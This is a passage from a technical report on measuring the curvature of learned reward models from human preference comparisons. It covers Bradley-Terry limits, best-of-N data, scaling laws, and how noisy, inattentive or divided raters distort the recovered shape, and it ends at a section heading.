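A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network made only of ReLU units and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the joints, where it is undefined. Automatic differentiation therefore returns a second derivative of zero, whatever shape the network has learned. Networks with smoother units have usable second derivatives in principle, but ripples in the learned function can distort them. In both cases, an analyst has to measure curvature over a finite distance.

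Suppose a ReLU network follows the running example with a joint every 50 words. With a spacing of 10 words, the second difference is zero at most lengths and −5 at a joint. With a spacing of 100 words, it is −1 everywhere (own calculation). This report combines the earlier results into the following procedure, which applies to any trained reward model.

1. Take a real answer and prepare versions of it that vary in the chosen feature, within the range that raters have seen. Moving the embedding directly can produce points that correspond to no text.
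2. Score the versions and compute the second difference at several spacings $h$.
3. Look for a range of spacings over which the estimate is stable. Errors of size $e$ in the scores can change the estimate by up to $4e/h^2$, which for $e=0.01$ is 0.04 at 100 words but 1 at 20 words.
4. Average over many answers and prompts.
5. Repeat with networks trained from different random starting points and on resampled raters, and report the spread.

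Scoring needs no new human judgements, so the analyst can also score hundreds of versions and fit a local quadratic to the scores by least squares. With several features, the fit gives the whole Hessian. If no range of spacings gives a stable value, the network hasn't learned a definite curvature there.

Experiments on image generators offer some evidence that fine-scale features of a reward model matter. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, define sharpness as the largest drop in reward within a small distance $\rho$ of an image, and approximate it with one step against the gradient. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score well on one reward model and tracked its scores on two others as stand-ins for human preference. Those two scores fell as sharpness rose, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. The correlations are weak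 evidence of a cause because both quantities change over the course of a single training run. Stronger evidence comes from training on the lowest reward in the neighbourhood instead of the reward at the image itself, which raised the scores on all three models across several training methods. Kim and Sim also ran a check with 17 human raters, which they say was too small to be conclusive.

Their sharpness is not a second derivative, though. If $n$ is the unit vector along the gradient, a Taylor expansion gives

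$$r(x)-r(x-\rho n) \approx \rho\,|\nabla r| - \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\, n^\top H n .$$

In the running example, at 200 words and with $\rho=0.01$, the slope contributes 0.02 to this measure and the curvature contributes 0.00005 (own calculation), so a steep but perfectly straight reward counts as sharp.

### How fast the error can shrink

A classic theorem by Charles Stone (1982) sets the limit for estimating a function without a formula. If the function has $s$ bounded derivatives in $d$ features, the error in its second derivatives after $n$ noisy measurements can shrink no faster than

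$$n^{-(s-2)/(2s+d)} .$$

With $s=4$, halving the error in the estimated curvature takes about 23 times as much data for one feature and 512 times as much for ten. Halving the error in the estimated reward takes about 5 times as much data for one feature and 23 times as much for ten (own calculation). An analyst may therefore have enough data to estimate the reward well but far too little to estimate its curvature.

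Stone's theorem concerns direct measurements, but comparisons should follow the same rate, since close pairs carry about as much information as ratings (own inference). This rate also agrees with the earlier result for a single point, where an error of $\varepsilon$ took on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ comparisons under the same smoothness. Those votes all concerned that point, whereas here they cover the whole feature space, and only a fraction of order $h^d$ fall within a distance $h$ of any given point. With $h$ of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, this multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, which gives Stone's exponent (own calculation). Concentrating the votes where the curvature is wanted therefore greatly reduces the number needed when there are many features.

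*Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modeling derivatives* finds that differentiating a fitted Gaussian process is optimal for one-dimensional regression, and that the same fit adapts to derivatives of different orders. No method can converge faster for every smooth function, but a neural network can do better on a particular reward, for example if that reward depends on only two combinations of ten features and the network finds them.

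### What a Bradley-Terry fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues study what reward the fit approaches as data grows, without assuming that a true reward exists. For each pair of answers, there is some probability that the first is recorded as the winner. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The limit is the true reward if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, but otherwise it depends on which pairs the developer chose to show.

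They checked this on synthetic data with rewards between −1 and 1, using one set of preferences that obeyed Bradley-Terry and another that violated it but had the same limiting reward. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was within about 0.1 of it in both cases. The predicted vote shares were wrong by 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. If a reward model for answer lengths had independent errors of 0.1 in each score, the second difference at a spacing of 100 words would still have a standard error of 0.24 (own calculation).

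One of their results shows how easily the construction of a dataset can create curvature. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, Bradley-Terry fits exactly and the learned reward is

$$r = \log\frac{p_+}{p_-}.$$

When a developer takes "good" (chosen) answers from one model and "bad" (rejected) ones from another, the fitted reward's Hessian is the Hessian of the chosen answers' log-density minus that of the rejected answers' log-density. Suppose lengths are normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 83 words for chosen answers and 150 for rejected ones. With length measured in hundreds of words, the fitted curvature is $1/1.5^2 - 1/0.83^2 \approx -1$, even if nobody ever compared two lengths (own calculation).

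Pukdee and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model when the chosen answer is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two answers are not independent. This concern applies when the edit itself determines which answer is labeled as chosen. When raters vote on the edited pairs, Bradley-Terry is suitable if it fits their vote shares, and edited pairs remain the cleanest way to vary one feature at a time (own inference).

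Two properties of the data, margin and connectivity, determine how fast the fit learns to rank answers. The margin is the difference in true reward between two answers, and an error smaller than the margin doesn't change their ranking. Connectivity compares how much two candidate reward functions differ on the training comparisons with how much they differ on the answers that matter. It is the smallest ratio of the first to the second over all pairs of candidates. For a reward that is linear in known features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, much like the coverage condition for quadratic fits. Connectivity also matters for curvature. It would be zero if raters saw only pairs equally far from 400 words, such as 300 and 500, because those pairs provide no information about curvature.

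The experiment on real data used linear rewards over embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each was trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy. Training on SHP, which had the best connectivity to the test set but smaller margins, gave 78%, and training on two safety-focused datasets gave 74% and 75%.

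### How best-of-N data bend the reward

Developers often build preference data by sampling $N$ answers from a model and labelling the best one as chosen. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such data. Let $F$ be the share of the model's answers that have a lower true reward than the answer in question. When outcomes vary continuously, their formulas simplify to

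$$(N-1)\log F \qquad\text{and}\qquad (N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F},$$

apart from a constant (own calculation). The first applies if the rejected answer is an independent draw from the model, and the second if it is the worst of $N$ independent draws.

Both targets are increasing functions of the true reward, so they rank answers exactly as it does, which is the property the paper emphasises. But they are nonlinear, so they change the reward's curvature along the gradient. The table gives the second derivative of each target (own calculation), assuming that the model in the running example produces lengths spread evenly between 100 and 700 words and that $N=4$.

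| Length in words | True reward | Rejected answer is a random draw | Rejected answer is the worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1 | −3 | −2.25 |
| 300 | −1 | −0.75 | +2.25 |
| 400 | −1 | Kink | Infinite spike |

When the rejected answer is the worst of four, the curvature has the wrong sign at every length within 150 words of the best. In the first target, the peak also becomes a corner, because the share of answers better than a given one is proportional to that answer's distance from the peak. With two features, the share is proportional to the square of the distance and the peak stays rounded. With three or more, the peak becomes flatter than a parabola (own calculation).

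The developer's choices determine the size of the curvature. It grows in proportion to $N-1$, and a different sampling model would change $F$, and therefore the whole profile, even if people's preferences stayed the same. The picks still identify the trade-offs between features, as other error-free comparisons do.

In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same batch of $N$. The chosen answer is then always truly better, and a model with unbounded scores can keep lowering the loss by increasing every score difference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when scores are bounded, the learned rewards approach the two targets above as $N$ grows. For smaller $N$, the size of the curvature depends largely on the bound.

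They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, because it widens the margins, and a small $N$ when labels are plentiful, because a large $N$ leaves answers of middling quality mostly uncompared. On prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The case for a small $N$ is stronger for estimating curvature, because comparisons between middling answers show how reward bends as it rises to its peak. Having people vote on those pairs is better still, because their errors give information about the size of each reward gap (own inference).

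### Scaling laws and the size of real datasets

Optimising a learned reward takes much less data than measuring its shape. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a developer can gain by optimising a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons, if the new policy may diverge from the original by at most $K$. They prove that the gain grows roughly as

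$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}} .$$

When data are the bottleneck, adding comparisons helps very little. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises their upper bound by only 37% (own calculation).

In a test of the law, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true reward gained, although plain $\log M$ explained almost as much.

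In a second run, they drew the labels at random from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the error-free labels. The law still explained about 95% to 96%, which is reassuring for optimisation. But even a perfect reward model would agree with only 66.4% of such labels (own calculation), so a test on single votes would barely detect an error in the reward's shape. The theory doesn't address curvature, because it treats the rewards of different answers as independent Gaussian variables and uses no features.

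The prompts in these experiments came from Arena 140K, a dataset of roughly 140,000 human votes that LMArena, the operator of Chatbot Arena, released in 2025. At 400 comparisons per coefficient, that many votes could support a full quadratic in 25 features, if the pairs varied those features well. Estimating curvature without a formula takes many more votes. For the straight-sided reward $-\ln\cosh(x-4)$, one second derivative at one point took about 14,000 comparisons. At that rate, measuring the Hessian at a single point with ten features, and so 55 directions, would take 770,000 comparisons, more than five times the dataset. Under Stone's rate with ten features and $s=4$, a dataset a hundred times as large would cut the error in curvature by a factor of only 1.7 (own calculation).

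A reward model can supply labels on a larger scale, as it did for the 300,000 pairs in the scaling study. However, any curvature fitted to those labels is the labelling model's, and it matches people's preferences only as well as that model does.

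## How noisy and uneven raters change the recovered shape

Nearly all the sample sizes so far assume that every rater has the same sensitivity on every pair. Real raters misclick, skim long answers, and differ in care and taste. Some of these problems only increase the number of votes needed, but others distort the result, so that even with unlimited votes the recovered curvature matches no rater's preferences.

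### Mistakes at a constant rate

Suppose that raters press the wrong button in a fraction $e$ of votes, whatever the pair. If one answer's reward exceeds the other's by $\Delta$, its probability of winning is

$$P = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

For close pairs, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is about $\tfrac12+\Delta/4$, so with an error rate of $e$ the log-odds are about $(1-2e)\Delta$. The mistakes shrink all small differences, the slope and the curvature by the same factor, preserving their signs and ratios. The sampling noise in a nearly even vote hardly changes, but the signal is multiplied by $1-2e$, so the same precision takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many votes. That is 1.2 times as many at a 5% error rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.25 times at 30% (own calculation).

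Mistakes distort the results for wide pairs more, because an answer can win at most a share $1-e$ of the votes. At a 20% error rate the log-odds cannot exceed 1.4, however bad the losing answer is. The table shows the second difference at the peak of the running example, where the true curvature is −1, as estimated by an analyst who has unlimited votes and ignores the mistakes (own calculation).

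| Spacing in words | Curvature with 5% mistakes | Curvature with 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| 100 | −0.90 | −0.59 |
| 220 | −0.81 | −0.46 |
| 300 | −0.61 | −0.30 |

The estimate shrinks as the spacing widens, as it did earlier for the straight-sided reward $-\ln\cosh(x-4)$, so an analyst could easily confuse the two cases.

The usual remedy is to add a lapse term, fitting $e$ along with the reward. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which amounts to $e=5\%$ because half of all random answers are right by luck. Close pairs aren't enough to estimate $e$, because their votes depend only on $(1-2e)\Delta$. The analyst also needs some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a 400-word answer against an 800-word one, where practically every dissenting vote is a mistake. A thousand votes on such pairs estimate a 5% error rate with a standard error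 of 0.7 percentage points. If the analyst instead assumes a 5% rate when raters make no mistakes, the curvature is overstated by 37% at a spacing of 220 words. Even when the error rate is known, a rate of 20% raises the number of comparisons needed at that spacing from 228 to about 1,600 (own calculation).

### Sensitivity that varies across the feature space

A constant error rate is a strong assumption, because raters may read short answers closely and skim long ones. Let $b(x)$ be their sensitivity when they compare two similar answers near $x$. The log-odds for a close pair are then the difference in reward multiplied by $b$ at the midpoint. Comparing $x+h$ with $x$ gives about $h$ times the value of $b\,r'$ at $x+h/2$, and comparing $x-h$ with $x$ gives about $-h$ times its value at $x-h/2$. Adding the two and dividing by $h^2$, as the second-difference method prescribes, gives

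$$(b\,r')' = b\,r'' + b'\,r'$$

in place of $r''$. The term $b\,r''$ is the true curvature in local units of noise. The term $b'r'$ is false curvature, and it doesn't shrink with more votes or closer pairs (own calculation).

If reward rises by 1 for every hundred words, and sensitivity $b$ falls linearly from 1 at 100 words to 0.5 at 600 words, then $r''=0$, $r'=1$ and $b'=-0.1$, so the measured curvature is −0.1 throughout. An analyst would report diminishing returns, with the slope halving over that range, even though returns are constant. Wrong labels have the same effect if they are concentrated on long answers. For example, an error rate that rises from zero to 25% over the same range also cuts sensitivity from 1 to 0.5.

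If raters' attention fades at that rate in the running example, the measured curvature is −1.1 at 200 words, −0.7 at 400, −0.1 at 700 and +0.1 at 800. The peak stays at 400 words, where the slope is zero. But adding up the log-odds between neighbouring lengths puts an 800-word answer only 3.5 units below the best one, while the true gap is 8 (own calculation). The measured reward therefore understates the harm that an optimiser could do by making answers longer.

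Close comparisons along one feature contain no contradiction that would expose the problem, since they perfectly fit a reward whose slope is $b\,r'$. Dividing the measured curvature by the measured slope gives

$$\frac{r''}{r'} + \frac{b'}{b},$$

so anyone who claims that the returns to length fall by 10% per hundred words has to rule out that attention falls by 10% per hundred words.

With several features, close comparisons give $bH + \tfrac12(\nabla b\,\nabla r^\top + \nabla r\,\nabla b^\top)$. The second term is an error caused by uneven sensitivity. It vanishes at a peak, where the slope is zero, and adds nothing to the second derivative in any direction along a level surface. The bending of level surfaces is therefore again safer to report than the curvature along the gradient. Mixed derivatives can still be distorted. For example, suppose reward depends on length alone, with a slope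 of 1, and each worked example lowers sensitivity by 0.2. Length and examples will then appear to have a mixed derivative of −0.1, as if they were substitutes (own calculation).

### Pooling careful and careless raters

Differences between raters can distort the recovered curvature even if each rater's sensitivity is constant across the reward range. Suppose the true reward is $r=x$, half the raters have a sensitivity of 2, and the other half guess. For a reward gap of $\Delta$, the pooled vote share is $\tfrac12\sigma(2\Delta)+\tfrac14$, which levels off at 75% (own calculation). The vote share of a single rater with the group's average sensitivity of 1 would instead approach 100%.

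| Gap in reward | Pooled vote share | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.09 |

The recovered shape depends on which pairs raters compare. If they compare every answer with a fixed anchor at $x=0$, the estimated rewards at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0.80 and 1.05. The second difference is −0.55, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. If they compare neighbours instead, each step is worth 0.80 and the second difference is zero, which is correct. Below the anchor, the same distortion produces a second difference of +0.55 (own calculation). Comparing every new answer with one reference answer, though natural for an evaluation, is therefore a poor way to measure shape. Repeating the study with another anchor would reveal the distortion, because the bend moves with the anchor.

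In this example, a lapse term fully corrects the distortion, because votes from a population in which half the people guess are indistinguishable from votes from people who all have a sensitivity of 2 and make mistakes 25% of the time. The correction is only approximate when nobody guesses but raters differ in sensitivity. If half the raters have a sensitivity of 1.5 and half 0.5, the log-odds of their pooled votes are 0.94 for a gap of 1 and 1.67 for a gap of 2. Comparisons with an anchor then give a false curvature of −0.22, and there is no plateau from which to estimate a lapse rate (own calculation).

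The same rater can also become less careful over the course of a day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider such changes in people who label under stress. They argue that independent shifts centred on a stable preference act as additional noise, which averaging tends to reduce. Averaging does not remove shifts that push judgements the same way for a long time. Shared working conditions may also correlate raters' errors, so that a batch of votes carries less information than its size suggests. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not measure the size of these shifts. Even independent shifts can affect the recovered curvature, because a sensitivity that varies around 1 flattens wide comparisons just as a mixture of people does (own inference).

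### Disagreement in taste

Even when every vote is sincere, pooling votes from raters who want different things can produce a shape that matches nobody's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. When votes are pooled, this can include who the rater is and whether she was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. In the paper's example, most users of an assistant for college applicants come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The trained assistant then mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones a great deal.

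Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if a developer compares all pairs of alternatives equally often and fits a separate score to each alternative, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats another one. Borda count depends largely on how many people prefer an alternative rather than how strongly they prefer it. Least-squares regression on ratings converges instead to the average reward across the hidden context. The researchers also use voting theory to show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If raters do this, the fitted shape partly reflects their misreporting.

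The theorem is about rankings, but pooling judges with different tastes can also create a peak in the recovered reward. In the earlier example, two equally common types of judge value each step to the right at +3 and −1. Both rewards are straight lines, and their average is a straight line that rises by 1 per step. When both types compare points with an anchor under a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled log-odds are 0.45 one step to the right, 0.23 at two steps and 0.09 at three (own calculation). The analyst sees a best point near one step, although half the judges want to go as far right as possible and the other half as far left as possible. Evenly scaled ratings would show the straight average, but fitting each type separately would be more useful because it would show both lines.

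Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution means that something outside the model's inputs is affecting the votes. They tested the method on a dataset that mixes votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness. It detected the conflict without any labels identifying it, and penalising answers with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Where the spread is large, the curvature estimated from the pooled data depends on the mix of raters, and splitting the data by rater or by instruction remedies this. If people differ only in what they like best, the ideal-point methods described earlier handle this more efficiently.

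### Why votes alone cannot separate reward from attention

A 50–50 vote can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that one is much worse in a way that few raters notice, such as a fluent answer with a subtle factual error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the first pair as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden. His model gives the log-odds for a pair as

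$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after full deliberation, $\beta\ge 0$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. The formula is motivated by the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information it requires. In that theory $\beta$ is one divided by the cost of information, so differences that are expensive to check get low attention. Xing treats the formula as a simplified description and doesn't claim to derive it in full from the theory.

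If attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, the votes place no restriction on the reward. For any proposed rewards and any $\beta$, setting $\eta=\ell-\beta\Delta$ reproduces the data. If defaults are ruled out, the votes restrict only the order of the rewards, and any rewards that rank the winner of each compared pair higher will fit, with $\beta=\ell/\Delta$. In the running example, the log-odds are 1.5 for 300 words against 200, 0.5 for 400 against 300, and 2 for 400 against 200. The true reward fits these votes with a sensitivity of 1. A straight line that rises by one unit per hundred words fits them equally well if the sensitivities are 1.5, 0.5 and 1 (own calculation). Xing emphasises that neither a larger network nor more votes of the same kind would make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. A Bayesian prior can separate them only by assuming which one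 is right.

Developers fit Bradley-Terry models anyway, and the result then depends on which pairs people compare, as the last section explained. Xing shows that when votes are close to even, the fit amounts to weighted least squares on the observed log-odds. His example has three items with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which could be answers of 200, 300 and 400 words with a straight-line reward. Most raters prefer the better item in every pair, with log-odds of $5\varepsilon$ between the first and second items and a small $\varepsilon$ for the other two pairs. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 0, $3.33\varepsilon$ and $2.67\varepsilon$. Uneven attention has turned a straight line into a peak at 300 words, with a second difference of $-4\varepsilon$. If nobody had compared the first item with the second, the second difference would have been $+\varepsilon$ (own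 calculation). No single reward function reproduces all three log-odds. Xing also looks for such cyclic inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, and the next section uses them to check fitted curvature.

### How inattention lowers the information in a vote

Xing also calculates how much a vote can reveal when attention is known. The Fisher information in one vote about the reward gap, which determines how precisely votes can measure it, is

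$$\beta^2\,p(1-p) \;\le\; \beta^2/4 .$$

Halving a rater's attention, $\beta$, quadruples the number of votes needed. Under Xing's bound, telling a gap of +0.5 from a gap of −0.5 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 14 votes at $\beta=1$ and 325 at $\beta=0.2$ (own calculation). When the analyst has many possible reward functions to choose from, a related bound depends on the sum of $\beta^2$ over all votes. Under this second bound, a thousand votes at $\beta=0.2$ count for about as much as 40 at $\beta=1$.

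If attention $\beta$ is also unknown, votes on a pair measure only the product $\beta\Delta$, so the information matrix for $\Delta$ and $\beta$ has rank one. Repeating the question makes the estimate of the product more precise but does not separate $\Delta$ from $\beta$.

These results complicate the usual advice to collect close pairs. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a vote is most informative about the reward gap when the outcome is most uncertain. But votes also split evenly when raters can't judge a pair, and those votes contain almost no information about reward. A program that keeps selecting pairs with even votes could spend its budget on pairs that raters can't judge (own inference).

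### What response times add

Measuring uneven attention directly requires a task in which the true gap is known. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap at zero to three levels in either direction. In separate fits for each person, the log-odds rose by between 0.45 and 2.70 per level, a sixfold range. Pooling people who differ this much would distort the curve recovered from anchored comparisons. If half the votes came from the least sensitive participant and half from the most sensitive, doubling the gap from one level to two would raise the log-odds by only 43% (own calculation).

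Response times carried more information than single choices about the size of the gap in quality between the two bars. Choices took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while a response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. This is still so little that response times help only when averaged over many trials. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one level of quality, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

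Xing suggests that response times could distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters fail to resolve. The experiment only partly supports this, because it tested perception rather than preference and included no hidden differences. A rater who misses a hidden difference, such as a factual error, may decide quickly and confidently.

The limitation is clearer in the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, where evidence accumulates at an average rate $v$ until it reaches a threshold $a$ for one option or the other. With noise of unit variance, the log-odds are $2av$ and the average decision time is $(a/v)\tanh(av)$. Raters with $a=1$ and $v=0.5$ vote exactly like raters with $a=0.5$ and $v=1$, but take four times as long (own calculation). We can therefore use choices and times together to determine both numbers and identify raters who stop too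 early. But $v$ still combines the size of the difference with how easy it is to see. Recording times seems worthwhile because annotation software can do it with almost no extra effort, and correcting for haste would remove one source of false curvature, though not the part that comes from differences that are hard to see.

### Estimating each rater's sensitivity

When the trouble is that raters differ in care, the analyst can keep their identities in the data and give each one a sensitivity. Two models are common. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, they appear side by side as

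$$q_k\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(\beta_k\Delta).$$

One model of uneven raters, used by Crowd-BT in 2013, gives rater $k$ her own rate of wrong labels. A second model multiplies the reward gap between two answers by her sensitivity. The two models make nearly the same predictions when the gap is small but differ when it is large. If a rater picks the better answer 73% of the time at a gap of 2, the first model predicts 79% at a gap of 4 and the second predicts 88% (own calculation). A few obvious pairs per rater therefore help to choose between the models as well as to estimate lapses.

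*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the second model with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating unobserved quantities and updating the parameters. Each item's score is a free parameter. I infer that the same steps would give the Hessian if the reward were instead a quadratic in known features.

1. From the current estimates, compute the log-odds $\eta_i$ of each recorded choice, and give the vote the weight $w_i=\tanh(\eta_i/2)/(2\eta_i)$, or ¼ if $\eta_i$ is zero.
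2. Hold the rewards fixed. Let $d_i$ be the estimated reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and set each rater's sensitivity to $\sum d_i \big/ \big(2\sum w_i d_i^2\big)$, summing over her votes.
3. Hold the sensitivities fixed and re-estimate the coefficients of the reward by weighted least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle, rescale the rewards to a standard size, adjust the sensitivities to match, and return to step 1.

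The rescaling is needed because votes depend only on the product of sensitivity and reward, so the absolute size of the curvature is set by convention. Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point. That point may not be the best fit, so trying several starting points is sensible. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, the algorithm outperformed the alternatives and still performed well with large numbers of spammers. Their code is public.

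In the pooled example above, this method would find log-odds of 2 and 4 for the careful half and zero for the guessers, and so recover the straight line. But it needs enough votes from each person. If the rewards are already known and a person's true sensitivity is 1, 50 votes at a reward gap of 1 give a standard error of 0.32, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 500 votes (own calculation). With only a few votes per person, estimating everyone's sensitivity overfits in the same way as estimating their ideal points. Priors reduce this overfitting by pulling extreme estimates towards typical values. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* includes a mild prior, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines a full Bayesian treatment of rater quality with closed-form updates.

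Some methods allow a rater's sensitivity to be negative, which means that she systematically picks the worse answer. Her votes become useful once they are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues use this approach for robots that learn from several experts, and they prove that the reward is then identifiable only up to a constant and an overall sign. Flipping the sign of the reward and of every sensitivity doesn't change the probability of any vote, but it turns every maximum of the reward into a minimum. Their training procedure chooses the sign by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where they did, it chose correctly about 99% of the time.

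A negative sensitivity may reflect different preferences rather than sabotage. In the earlier example of the college assistant, a model that assumes one shared reward would classify poorer applicants as adversarial and reverse their votes as errors. Before reversing any votes, an analyst should check whether the raters with negative sensitivities agree with one another on some identifiable group of questions (own inference).

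A single number per rater also misses habits that have nothing to do with quality. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that Crowd-BT treats a biased worker as a random one, so her votes contribute nothing. In the FactorBT model, which Shejole and colleagues describe, each vote instead depends partly on the reward gap and partly on irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen. Length could be treated as such a feature only if the analyst already knew that people should not care about it.

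None of these models removes the false curvature that arises when every rater's attention fades in the same way. If the fading differs between raters, fitting each rater separately can reveal it. Each rater's ratio of measured curvature to measured slope is $r''/r'+b'/b$, so raters with the same reward but different ratios must differ in $b'/b$ (own calculation).

### Correcting each rater's scale

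Raters differ in how harsh they are and how much of the scale they use. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for both after the reward model is trained. For each rater, the method fits a straight line predicting her ratings from the model's scores. It then moves her slope and offset towards the population average, by more when her ratings are few or erratic. The weight on her own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of her estimate.

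Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, it predicted held-out ratings with 8.58% less error than a single line fitted to everybody. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which alone reduced error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slopes. The method was worse than the common line with around three ratings per person and needed about five to beat it. Fitting each person's line without the adjustment needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line.

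How much this correction helps in estimating curvature depends on the study's design. If one person rates all three lengths in a second difference, her offset cancels and her slope only rescales the result. Offsets do not cancel when different people rate each length. For example, if the people who rate the 400-word answers are one unit harsher than the rest, the second difference at a spacing of 100 words rises by 2, and the running example's curvature of −1 becomes +1 (own calculation). Showing all three lengths to the same person avoids this, and correcting offsets afterwards is the next best option.

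A linear correction can't remove the curvature in a rater's scale. It also leaves the order of answers unchanged as long as the rater's slope is positive, and in Raj's test the accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without it. The correction increased the error for 28.1% of raters, presumably including some with unusual scales whom it pulled too far towards the average. On a dataset of ordinal preferences, it improved results by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. In a separate test with reward models trained to predict coherence, it made predictions much worse for two of the four base models. The correction seems most useful for numerical ratings when each rater has supplied at least a handful, and after a check on held-out data.

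### Asking the same question twice

Having raters judge some pairs twice shows whether they differ in reliability. In the pooled example, 69% of votes favour the better answer at a gap of 1. If every rater had that probability of choosing the better answer, a person would give the same answer twice 57% of the time. If half the raters were careful and half were guessing, the figure would be 65%. About 420 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish these two cases at three standard errors (own calculation). Raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come much later, with the two answers in the opposite order.

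High agreement among a person's own repeated votes can also come from differences in taste. A careless rater's agreement with the majority drifts towards 50%, while a rater with different tastes reliably opposes the majority on certain pairs. Repeating the comparisons can't reveal attention that fades equally for everyone because, by Xing's argument, it measures the same product again.

### Changing how people choose

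The remaining option is to change the raters' behaviour to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the simulated delivery game from Knox's earlier work. They taught people how many points each event was worth, then tried to get them to judge path segments either by summed reward or by regret, the shortfall from the best possible decisions.

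In the first experiment, the screen displayed one of these quantities for each segment. About 40 people in each group made 35 to 50 comparisons. Their choices moved significantly towards the displayed quantity, and rewards learned from those choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often. This shows that people can follow either rule, but the display can't be used in practice because computing it requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn.

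The second experiment trained people to calculate either regret or summed reward themselves, with ten people in each group. Each group's choices again moved significantly towards the rule it was taught. Rewards learned from people trained on regret improved, but those learned from people trained on summed reward performed comparatively poorly. When people trained in the delivery game judged a different game, only the training on summed reward still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question, the easiest intervention, had significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

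The experiments did not measure curvature, and they focused more on which quantity people judge than on how attentively they judge it. Because participants were taught the reward, we also can't tell from the results whether people trained to apply a formula would still express preferences of their own. Training raters to read both answers in full, or highlighting the passages that differ, would be a more direct way to raise attention on long answers and would also test the fading-attention explanation. An analyst could randomly assign raters to the ordinary interface or an improved one. If the improved interface raises sensitivity by the same factor at all lengths, $r''/r'+b'/b$ stays unchanged. If it moves towards zero as attention improves, at least some of the apparent diminishing returns came from the raters' reading habits (own inference).

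## Checking whether the estimated curvature is real

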